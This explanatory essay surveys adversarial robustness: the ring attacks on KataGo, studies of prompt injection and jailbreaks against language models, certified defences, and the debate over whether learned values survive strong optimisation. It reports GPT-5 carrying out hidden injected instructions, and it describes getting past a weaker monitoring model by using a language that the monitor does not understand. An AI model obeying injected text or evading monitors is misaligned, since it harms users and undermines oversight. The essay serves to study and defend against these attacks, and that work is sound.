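The opponent is nevertheless bad at Go, and human amateurs beat it. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it learned little besides how to exploit KataGo.

People can use the strategy too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without a computer's help. The researcher also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would beat virtually anyone. Other players have since used ring attacks against several other leading programs.

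Go enthusiasts and professionals had been practising with KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited this weakness. Their games tested KataGo extensively on typical inputs without revealing a failure that a person can produce at will.

### Three attempts to defend KataGo

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of 50 games against the updated program. But after the opponent trained further, it won 47% of 400 games in which KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

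*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested a later version of this defence and two others by training new opponents against each.

| Defence | Games lost to a newly trained opponent, at 65,536 positions per move |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-made ring positions, to May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

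One opponent found a flaw unrelated to rings in a slightly older version of the first defence. The opponent got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating earlier positions prevented KataGo from recapturing. It won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but did worse when KataGo looked further ahead.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest opponent, trained the opponent to beat the new KataGo, and repeated this nine times. With a little look-ahead, each version of KataGo beat the earlier opponents nearly every time. The last opponent, trained with about a quarter of KataGo's computing power, still won 42% of games against the last KataGo. A separate opponent that had never met the intermediate versions used less than 5% of KataGo's computing power. It won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions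 per move but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence did make KataGo harder to beat.

The third defence tested a possible explanation for the flaw. KataGo's network analyses the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suggested that this might be why it misjudges large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The program reached roughly the level of top human players but also lost to ring attacks. The researchers now suspect that self-play training is the cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits its blind spots.

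People find the successful ring attacks much alike and all easy to defend against. KataGo learned to handle each variant it trained on but didn't learn the general idea that an amateur picks up quickly. It can evidently be extremely strong on average without that idea.

The attackers had an advantage in these experiments because they adapted last. Stopping any one fixed attacker took little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training against a much larger and more varied collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure, if the attacks can be generated with less computing power.

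### Accuracy against robustness in image classifiers

Early research on image classifiers suggested that improving accuracy might reduce robustness. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that the more accurate ones tended to be less robust. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) argued that the two goals can conflict even in principle.

Suppose, for example, that one obvious feature of a picture indicates the right class 95% of the time, and that 10,000 faint features each lean very slightly towards that class. The average of the faint features is 0.03 in the right direction, with a standard deviation of 0.01, so a classifier that uses this average is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can shift every faint feature by 0.06 moves the average to 0.03 in the wrong direction, and the classifier is then wrong 99.9% of the time.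 A classifier that uses only the obvious feature is almost five percentage points less accurate on ordinary pictures, but it stays at 95% under attack if a shift of that size is too small to affect the obvious feature.

Accuracy and robustness may not conflict on real photographs. *A Closer Look at Accuracy Versus Robustness* (2020) found that images of different classes in standard datasets differ by more than the usual attacks can change an image, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust should exist, although training may not find it. The classifiers in these studies are now old, and newer results don't show a strict trade-off. The billion-parameter ImageNet network of 2024 beat the most robust network on the RobustBench leaderboard in both accuracy and robustness, although ordinary networks are still more accurate on unaltered photographs.

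### Capability and attacks on language models

The UK AI Security Institute compared language models' scores on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. Differences in GPQA score accounted for only about 10% of the variation in attack success (R² = 0.097).

An R² of 0.097 corresponds to a correlation of about −0.31, which is weak but not zero. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which describes the competition, says that more capable models tended to be slightly less vulnerable. Two later studies of prompt injection found similar correlations of −0.31 across 13 models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*) and −0.28 with a different capability benchmark (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *INFUSE*). With so few models, any one of these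 correlations could easily be due to chance, but together they suggest that capability helps a little and that other things matter much more.

How often attacks succeed seems to depend partly on the developer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on GPQA, but in the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Among models from the same developer, the more capable ones sometimes fail less often. In order of increasing capability, the rate was 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. However, a company may also put more safety work into its best model, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of capability.

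In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 was more vulnerable than the much smaller GPT-5 Nano. Attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 8.4% of the time against GPT-5 Nano. GPT-5 often treated the hidden instructions as part of its task and carried them out along with the user's request. It completed the user's request in 94.3% of the attacked runs.

Capability can help an attacker, because a model has to be competent enough to carry out a harmful instruction. Attacks on GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much older model, succeeded 16.8% of the time, less often than attacks on GPT-5, but it completed only 17.5% of its tasks when nobody was attacking it. Some of its apparent resistance was probably incompetence. The UK AI Security Institute mentions another way capability can help an attacker, who can get past a weaker monitoring model by using a language or code that the chatbot understands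 and the monitor does not.

### More time to think

A developer can also make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer before it answers. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this helped o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models, resist attacks. In one experiment, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage, which the attacker filled with text meant to cause a wrong answer. The attacks succeeded less often when the model reasoned for longer, and in many cases the success rate fell towards zero. The researchers had not trained the models on these attacks or told them what to expect.

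This is some of the best evidence that more capable systems are more robust, but it applies mainly to tasks with clear rules. When Zaremba and colleagues tested harmful requests instead, attackers often found wordings that made it unclear whether answering broke the policy, and extra reasoning didn't reliably help. They compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law more carefully with more time but can't close a loophole in it.

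Later results are mixed. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reasoning also makes smaller open models more robust, unless attackers can see the reasoning, in which case it makes them less robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps most when the attacked input resembles the model's training data, so models that are already robust gain the most. In the 2025 competition, reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet only marginally more robust, and longer reasoning made almost no difference to o3-mini.

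KataGo's look-ahead is also a kind of thinking time. More of it reduced KataGo's losses from 97% to 72%, but this took examining about 2,400 times as many positions per move.

### Errors without an attacker

Highly capable models also make simple mistakes when nobody is trying to cause them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, each with an original and three variants. The variants have changes, such as new names or a different layout, that should not affect the difficulty.

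The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer every question in a group correctly four times, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure.

| Model | Single try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
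| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 2.2% chance of error on each answer, it would get all 16 answers right only about 70% of the time. It does much better because it gets the same few questions wrong on almost every try. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model always failed and half from questions it sometimes got right.

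Models often fail a question but answer very similar ones perfectly. For each of the 12 best models, most of the four-version question groups with any errors had errors on only one version. In one group about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, and there were hardly any errors on the other three. A test with only one version of each question would have a good chance of missing such a failure.

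The 86% doesn't estimate reliability in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues searched mildly for failures by keeping only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on one try, which is below the best models' single-try scores, and nobody asked them to answer the questions again.

People and models have difficulty with different types of question, though. Across the types, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. Models almost always solved the logic problems on which people did worst, but had trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. What people find difficult is therefore a poor guide to where a model will make errors.

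More capable models were generally more consistent here, unlike in the attack studies, where capability made little difference. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of capability, because both scores in the table come from the same questions. There were exceptions, such as Google's flagship Gemini 4 Carbon, which was less consistent than the mid-range Gemini 4 Neon. Neon got 85.8% of groups entirely right. More reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency score from 63.1% to 80.5%, but nearly all of that gain was on questions that didn't depend on vision. On questions about reading pictures, the score rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%.

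### What size adds to targeted training

Commercial models differ in size, data and safety training at once, so it is hard to tell what each contributes. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of size by training text classifiers from one model family, ranging from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. Without training against attacks, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model about 50 times larger than another was easier to fool, and on a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

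Adversarial training had a much larger and more dependable effect. On several tasks, five rounds of it reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness but used more computing power.

Larger models also generalized better to attacks that differed from those in training. The training attacks added text to the end of a message. When Howe and colleagues inserted the text slightly earlier instead, the large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. But when the text came at the beginning, no model resisted it reliably.

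At any given model size, attackers had the advantage. If the defender doubled the computing power used for adversarial training, the attacker could restore the previous success rate by less than doubling its own. This advantage shrank as models grew, and if the trend continues, attacking a large enough model will take more computing power than defending it. The result supports the view that scale will solve the problem, provided that developers continue adversarial training as models grow and attackers don't find a better method.

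Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured how much computing power it takes to jailbreak three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5. Going from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters multiplied the computing power needed for a 50% success rate by about 20 for a gradient attack, but by only 2.8 for ready-made prompt templates. The larger model has 14 times as many parameters and so takes roughly 14 times as much computing power to run, which accounts for much of the 20-fold increase. An attacker can also choose the method that needs less computing power, and after ten attempts the templates had worked on 94% of requests to the largest model, compared with 99% for the smallest.

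These experiments fit the UK AI Security Institute's view that protection depends mostly on the effort a company puts into its defences. Making a model more capable reduces its errors in ordinary use and helps it benefit more from adversarial training. But KataGo was already far stronger than any human player when it lost 97% of its games to an opponent that amateurs could beat. It became harder to beat through training on the attacks.

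## Can a proof give what a test cannot?

Training on attacks made KataGo and many image classifiers harder to break, but nobody can show that a model is safe by attacking it and failing. A failed attack shows only that one search, with one budget, found nothing. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no input in a stated region changes the model's answer. For an image $x$ and a radius $r$, it establishes that

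$$f(x')=f(x)\quad\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x'-x\rVert\le r.$$

A certificate covers every altered image within the radius, including those nobody would think to try, so its guarantee doesn't depend on how rare failures are or how good the attacker is. A successful attack puts an upper limit on the distance from an image to the nearest error, while a certificate puts a lower limit on it.

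### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to get certificates for a classifier of any size. Take a photograph and make many copies, each with different random noise added to its brightness values. An ordinary classifier $f$ labels every copy, and the smoothed classifier $g$ gives whichever label wins the vote:

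$$g(x)=\arg\max_c \Pr\big[f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big],\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Suppose there are two classes, and $f$ labels a proportion $p$ of the noisy copies "cat". An attacker now changes the photograph by $\delta$. The noisy copies of the new photograph are spread over nearly the same region as those of the old one, so the vote can't change much. To find out how much, Cohen and colleagues asked which classifier would lose the most "cat" votes, out of all those that start with a proportion $p$. It turns out to be one with a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, and its proportion of "cat" votes falls to

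$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than $z$ standard deviations above its mean. "Cat" still wins if this is above one half, which means that

$$\lVert\delta\rVert<R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, the radius is $0.5\times2.33$, or about 1.16. Ford and colleagues used the same formula to estimate how far a photograph is from the nearest error, but they had to assume a flat boundary. Here a flat boundary is the worst case, so the guarantee holds for any $f$. But it applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the original $f$ may still make an error right next to the photograph.

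Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling, which means the number of samples limits the certificate just as it limits a test. If all $n$ noisy copies get the same label, then at 99.9% confidence $p$ could still be as low as $0.001^{1/n}$. For 100,000 copies this is 0.99993, which gives a radius of about $3.8\sigma$. Even a classifier that gave every possible image the same label, and so had an infinite true radius, could not get a larger certificate from that many copies. A million copies would raise the cap only to about $4.3\sigma$. The certificate for any given image also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

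These radii are small. With a total change of length 1.0, an attacker could alter one pixel by 255 brightness levels or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, so a radius of 1.16 is less than 1% of that distance, and the cap of 3.8 for $\sigma=1$ is about 3%. Both are below the length of about 6 that the usual ImageNet attacks can reach. But the noise is much larger. With $\sigma=0.5$, a typical noisy copy of a 224 by 224 photograph is 194 away from the original, further than a different photograph would typically be.

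More noise gives larger radii but makes the picture harder to recognise. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a radius of at least $r$. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 67% for the classifier with the least noise to 44% for the one with the most. Certifying one image took 110 seconds. Later versions remove the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* still ranked these versions highest for ImageNet in its 2026 comparison, although its own method ran 9 to 12 times faster.

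High accuracy on ordinary inputs doesn't guarantee that smoothing will work. Głuch and Urbanke (2019), in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, give an example with two separate discs of radius 1, one for each class. A classifier that answers "left" inside the left disc and "right" everywhere else makes no errors, because inputs never come from outside the discs. But if smoothing adds noise with $\sigma=1.5$, only about 20% of the noisy copies of an input at the centre of the left disc stay inside it, and even fewer do for inputs elsewhere in the disc. The smoothed classifier therefore always answers "right" and is wrong half the time. They show that in high dimensions, smoothing can turn an exponentially small error rate into a substantial one.

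### Proofs without sampling

A certificate can avoid sampling if there is a limit on how quickly the model's score can change. Suppose a positive score means "cat" and the score changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance. A picture with score $f(x)$ then keeps its label within a radius of $|f(x)|/K$. For the simple cat classifier described earlier, with 150,528 weights of 0.01 or −0.01, $K$ is about 3.9, so a picture with a score of 1 has a certified radius of 0.26.

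For a deep network, multiplying the limits of the separate layers gives a value for $K$. But if each of 20 layers could double a distance, the product would be over a million and the certified radius would be too small to be useful. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) therefore build networks from layers that never increase the distance between two inputs, so that $K$ is 1. Most earlier networks of this kind had 32 million parameters or fewer. Their networks have one to two billion and improve certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8 percentage points at a radius of 1.

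Other methods analyse an already trained network. Bound propagation starts with a range for each input value and works out, layer by layer, a range that must contain each later value. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is still above the highest possible score for every other class, the proof is complete. But the ranges can become much too wide. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example with two inputs between −1 and 1. One layer calculates their sum and their difference, each of which lies between −2 and 2. The next layer adds those two results. Simple interval arithmetic gives a range of −4 to 4 for the total, but the second input cancels out, so the total is twice the first input and must lie between −2 and 2. Better methods avoid this by expressing every bound in terms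 of the original inputs.

If the bounds are still too loose, an exact verifier splits the problem into cases. A common kind of neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so the verifier can calculate tighter bounds for each possibility separately. This always gives a definite answer eventually, but 50 undecided neurons could require $2^{50}$ cases, or about $10^{15}$. Memory is also a limit, though Vorobyov and Ilyushin reduced peak memory on each processor by 34% to 39% by dividing wide networks between two processors, without changing the bounds.

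Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The largest network, an image classifier from a 2022 benchmark, had 138 million parameters, but only 18 questions were about it, and some let the attacker change just one pixel. The vision transformers, whose design is closer to that of language models, had two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters.

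A set of classifiers trained to be easy to verify shows what accuracy is possible. The verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images.

| Images and permitted change to each value | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
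| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

The wider network in the second row has lower certified accuracy than the one above it, but it may well be more robust. Its true robust accuracy is between 60.3% and 74.6%, depending on the undecided images, while the first network's is between 66.0% and 72.6%. At 8/255, the most robust network on the RobustBench leaderboard keeps 75.3% accuracy under attack, more than twice the certified figure in the table. Better methods would close part of that gap, since *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) notes that networks with a limit on $K$ do best at 8/255.

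Verification software can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition, including the winner, gave at least one incorrect or unsupported answer. Rounding is one source of error, because the proofs often assume exact arithmetic, which computers don't use. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to produce a proof that other software can check.

### What the certificate is about

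As with adversarial training, somebody has to choose the permitted changes in advance, and a limit on the change to each pixel does not cover a sticker, a shadow or a different camera angle. Researchers can specify more realistic changes, but the range they can verify may be tiny. One benchmark in the competition covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. Another uses a neural network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits, so its proofs cover only the slants this second network produces.

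Stating the property to be proved is even harder. A verifier needs a formula that defines which outputs are acceptable for each input, and nobody has such a formula for "this message is dangerous". If one existed, it could replace the learned filter. Image certificates avoid the problem by assuming that one person's label for a photograph is right throughout the region. They guarantee that the classifier's answer stays the same there, whether or not it is correct, so a classifier that labelled every image "cat" would earn a certificate for all of them.

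*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, November 2026) illustrates this. Jung and Szyller gave wrong labels to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, choosing images that were probably close to a boundary between classes, and called these images canaries. They then trained classifiers with several defences. For each canary whose wrong label a classifier had learned, they searched for a small change to the image that would bring back the original label.

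With the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on the ordinary test was 49.4% without canaries and 51.3% with them, so the score did not reveal a problem. Yet the search restored the original label of 91.1% of the learned canaries, while an ordinary attack of the same size succeeded on only 36.8% of the test images that the classifier got right. Two other forms of adversarial training had nearly the same robust accuracy, but the search restored the original labels of 88.6% of the learned canaries for one and 64.3% for the other.

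The 91.1% figure is not an estimate of how often the classifier would fail in use. A mislabelled image is surrounded by similar images with the right label, so a small change should undo the mistake. The more useful finding is that a classifier can have hundreds of weak points, in places known to the auditor, while its robust accuracy barely changes.

The certified defences also had weak points, but their certificates revealed them. With randomised smoothing, the average certified radius was 0.449 for ordinary images and 0.061 for canaries. Jung and Szyller found no successful change inside any certified radius, so every guarantee held. For each of these canaries, however, the guaranteed label was the wrong one that they had planted.

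### Certificates for language models

Text has no agreed measure of distance, so researchers who want a certificate have to define the region of inputs it covers. One benchmark in the verification competition deals with questions such as whether the user is talking to a robot. A language model turns each sentence and several paraphrases of it into lists of 30 numbers, and the verifier checks that a small classifier, with about 4,000 parameters, gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box that contains them. Most points in the box don't correspond to any sentence, and a new paraphrase may fall outside it. The proof also doesn't cover the language model's conversion of sentences into numbers.

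Another option is to count how many words or tokens the attacker changes. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, did this for Llama-3 with a form of smoothing that randomly removes parts of the prompt. In the simplest version, the model responds to many copies of a 100-token prompt, each keeping 10 random tokens, and the majority of its responses decides whether it refuses. If the attacker changes three tokens, about 73% of the copies contain none of the changes. The attack can therefore affect at most about 27% of the responses, so the refusal is safe if more than about 77% were originally refusals. If the attacker changes seven tokens, fewer than half of the copies are unaffected, and there is no guarantee even if every response was originally a refusal.

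Cheng and colleagues report that their defence reduced the success rate of gradient attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%, but they measured this reduction in tests rather than proving it. The certificate covers only a limited number of changed positions in the part of the prompt that they allow to vary, so it does not apply when someone rewrites the whole request.

SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, changes random characters in many copies of the prompt and combines the responses. Its certificate depends on the assumption that a jailbreak always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this is rarely true, because jailbreaks' success rate falls gradually as more characters change. It replaces the assumption with a probability estimated from known attacks. This makes the guarantee more realistic, but it still depends on how future attacks behave.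 *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) describes another smoothing method, which also works on closed commercial models because it needs only their responses.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, ask how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. They treat the possible answers as a tree that branches at every token. The model assigns a probability to each branch, so if they find one harmful answer with a probability of 1 in 5,000, the total probability of harm must be at least that high. They look for such answers by pushing the model's internal activity in a direction associated with harmful responses. This lower bound is valid even if the direction is poorly chosen, because they calculate each answer's probability from the original model.

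This is a real proof about a large language model, but it puts a lower bound on how dangerous the model is and does not show that the model is safe. The upper bound still comes from random sampling and has the same limits as the rule of three. Nazeri and colleagues also say that listing all harmful answers is infeasible, so they leave it to an "oracle" to decide whether an answer is harmful. The oracle may be a human moderator or another trained classifier. If it is a classifier, its errors carry over to the bound.

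A developer could extend such a bound from one prompt to many by drawing prompts at random. They might then show, with 99% confidence, that at most one prompt in 10,000 from a given source leads to a harmful answer. Even if the calculation is rigorous, the result again describes an average, and it gives no protection against someone who chooses the prompt.

### The case for partial guarantees

Supporters of certification can accept all of this and still argue that a partial guarantee is worth having. Within the class of changes a certificate covers, no adaptive attack can change the model's answer. Certificates can also help after a model is released. Suppose a classifier receives an image that someone may have altered, and it can certify its answer within a radius of 1. If the alteration was smaller than that, the classifier would have given the same answer to the original. A person can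 review the images whose answers it cannot certify.

Simple measures can sometimes exclude a whole class of failures. If filter B's odd string uses characters that ordinary messages never need, a few lines of conventional code can delete those characters before the message reaches the filter. No string made of them can then affect the verdict, whatever the filter has learned. This works without anyone having to define a dangerous message, but it doesn't stop odd strings made of ordinary letters.

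Proofs are most useful for narrow components with a few measurable inputs. The best-known example in the competition is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the positions and movements of the aircraft. Engineers can specify what the advice should be over ranges of those inputs, so the proofs aren't limited to small regions around test examples. When researchers first verified these networks, some of the 186 checks took days and others never finished. The competition now allows less than two minutes for each.

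Ladner and colleagues include similar tasks from other fields, such as checking that a network's estimate of an aircraft part's remaining life changes in the right direction as sensor readings change. Another is proving that a network can keep a small drone stable. That proof relies on a second neural network, trained to approximate the physics, to simulate the drone's movements, so the guarantee applies to the real drone only if the approximation is good enough.

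## Does a failure that must be searched for matter?

A failure that appears only under search matters if a person or process will search for it. Probably nobody will attack a family photo library, but a company that trains a chatbot to score highly with a learned judge is searching for the judge's errors, even if unintentionally.

Researchers who study the long-term dangers of AI have argued about this for years, usually as part of a larger debate over whether a model that reproduces human judgement well has learned human values well enough to guide a powerful system.

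### The argument from faces

In 2009, Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile. A machine that shared all our values but had no equivalent of boredom might fill the future with repeats of one perfect moment. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that learning from data doesn't usually produce this kind of error. Faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, yet image generators trained on photographs don't leave off noses. A child drawing from memory might leave off the nose, just as a person listing human values might forget boredom. Grace once saw a generated face made of neon green goo, but guesses that developers could make such cases very rare.

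Grace also doubts that learned values have to be exactly right. People's values differ, and a machine whose values fell within the human range might be no worse a guide than another person, though nobody knows how close its values would need to be.

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied that the real test is whether the image a model rates as most face-like looks human. Ordinary image classifiers fail tests of this kind. For example, Salvatore and colleagues produced images that a classifier identified as cats but people saw as noise.

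Critics of Soares's reply pointed out that nobody makes pictures by maximising the score. A generator draws a sample from the range of pictures it has learned, and more computing power makes the samples more realistic, not more extreme. Ege Erdil, another participant in the debate, answered that people avoid doing so because they know it would fail. In Erdil's view, that failure shows that it is dangerous to connect a powerful search to a model that is reliable only on familiar inputs.

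These two ways of using a model are the ends of a single scale. Some image generators combine a general model of pictures, $p(x)$, with a classifier that estimates the probability that a picture shows a face. They then draw pictures in proportion to

$$p(x)\;p(\text{face}\mid x)^{w},$$

where $w$ sets how strongly the classifier influences the result. With $w=1$, this is ordinary sampling of faces. As $w$ grows, it approaches a search for the classifier's favourite picture.

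Suppose the general model produces one grotesque picture for every million normal faces, and the classifier gives normal faces a probability of 0.9 and the grotesque picture a probability of 1. With $w=1$, about one sample in 900,000 is grotesque. With $w=10$, about one in 350,000 is, and with $w=131$, about half are. Grace's argument works for low values of $w$ and Soares's for high ones, so which of them is right depends on how a system would use the values it had learned.

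A system that only imitated typical human decisions would be relatively safe, but Erdil notes that it would never come up with a plan that people wouldn't think of. One critic replied that a plan generator could also learn from simulated results, so it wouldn't be limited to human examples. The critic compared an unworkable plan, which would usually fail harmlessly, to a grotesque picture. The more worrying failure would be like responding to a request for a picture of a happy person with a perfectly realistic picture of a corpse. The critic would guard against this by improving the judge along with the generator.

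Erdil's other objection is that a low average error rate doesn't limit the damage if a single mistake could be catastrophic. By contrast, a website that shows one bad face in a million loses almost nothing, and its developers can correct the model.

### What GPT-4's moral judgement shows

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, made a related case from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model. GPT-4 could distinguish good outcomes from bad ones almost as reliably as an average person. Barnett argued that MIRI's researchers had thought one difficulty would be producing an explicit function that ranks outcomes as people do, and that GPT-4 came close to being such a function. Barnett didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes, or that those researchers had expected AI systems never to understand human values.

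Yudkowsky illustrated the difficulty with a wish. Someone asks a genie to get their mother out of a burning building, and the genie throws her out. GPT-4 would normally understand what the person wanted.

In the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Yudkowsky replied that predicting what people will approve of had never seemed hard for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. He said the hard part is making a system pursue what people value, and that complex values make this harder because more has to go right. Another commenter argued that a program could also get human-level moral judgement by phoning a stranger, and nobody would call that progress on AI safety. Others answered that a stranger is slow and doesn't know the context, whereas a language model can be part of the system and follow its reasoning at every step.

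Some of this disagreement is about the meaning of "human values", which can be what people say when asked or what they would endorse after long reflection. GPT-4's answers are evidence about the first. Soares argued that even a person's answers to moral questions don't specify something a powerful system could safely maximise.

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a collection of brief posts, Barnett argued that GPT-4's good behaviour probably generalises to new situations, much as a person's would, but added that this doesn't show that systems smarter than people will be easy to align.

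Barnett's evidence is essentially an agreement score on ordinary moral questions. Vojta Kovarik, another commenter on Barnett's essay, suggested a more demanding test. Kovarik accepted that language models already care about people's preferences in some sense, but asked whether they still would under much stronger optimisation. A model that resists jailbreaks without extra filters on its inputs or outputs is one thing that would change Kovarik's mind. Developers have made progress on this, but even GPT-6 Astra fails to refuse some of the jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests.

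### Can training remove the errors?

If developers could train these errors away, it would matter much less what was searching for them. In their 2018 exchange, Christiano expected adversarial training to remove the errors, given a large enough network and enough data, while Yudkowsky expected odd errors to remain.

Yudkowsky's full prediction, quoted in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, also covered timing. He thought that by the time anyone was trying to build human-level AI with machine learning, every competitive method would have errors that a powerful intelligence could find. He still wanted the work to continue, and would have recommended giving Ian Goodfellow, a pioneer of adversarial training, $1 billion if Goodfellow could use it productively.

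Zack M. Davis, who wrote the essay in 2024, leaned towards Christiano's view but cautioned that this was a non-expert's opinion. Davis thought that better methods, perhaps with more computing power, could remove most of the errors. One reader disagreed, suspecting that adversarial training makes a network rely less on particular features without fixing the underlying problem.

Yudkowsky's forecast has held up so far, since searches still find errors in the most robust image classifiers and jailbreaks in leading chatbots. Christiano's claim remains untested because nobody has trained a network at the scale it may require, but developers have to work with the models they can build now.

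### When nobody is searching

In the eighth essay of *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith (2025) argues that a model can make strange, non-human errors and still be reliable enough. Image classifiers misclassify adversarial examples that wouldn't fool a person, yet they work well in many real uses, including on pictures somewhat unlike their training data. Carlsmith thinks AI systems with non-human motives might also be reliable enough.

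The evidence supports this when inputs aren't chosen to target the model's weaknesses. Testers can then measure how often the model will fail, as long as failures aren't too rare. The main danger is an ordinary change in how the model is used, like the switch from whole photographs to tight crops that made EVA-02 much less accurate.

Davis gives another reason to care about adversarial examples when there is no attacker. They show that a network hasn't learned quite the category its developers had in mind, so they have less basis for predicting its behaviour on new inputs. Carlsmith agrees that non-human reasoning adds uncertainty, but points out that developers can also gain confidence from seeing how a model behaves on new kinds of input.

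### When the number of uses is very large

If a model is used a billion times a day, a rare failure can occur without anyone searching for it. But higher volume doesn't make each use more likely to fail, so a failure with a rate of one in a billion still happens only about once a day.

Whether one failure a day is acceptable depends on the harm. If each failure costs $1,000 to fix, that is a trivial expense for a large service, but one a day is far too many if a single failure could do irreversible damage. Carlsmith expects that if a few copies of an AI system misbehaved on very odd inputs, developers could use the others to help deal with the problem. This is plausible if the failures are scattered and people notice them, but less so if a single event, such as a change in the news, sends the same odd input to thousands of copies at once.

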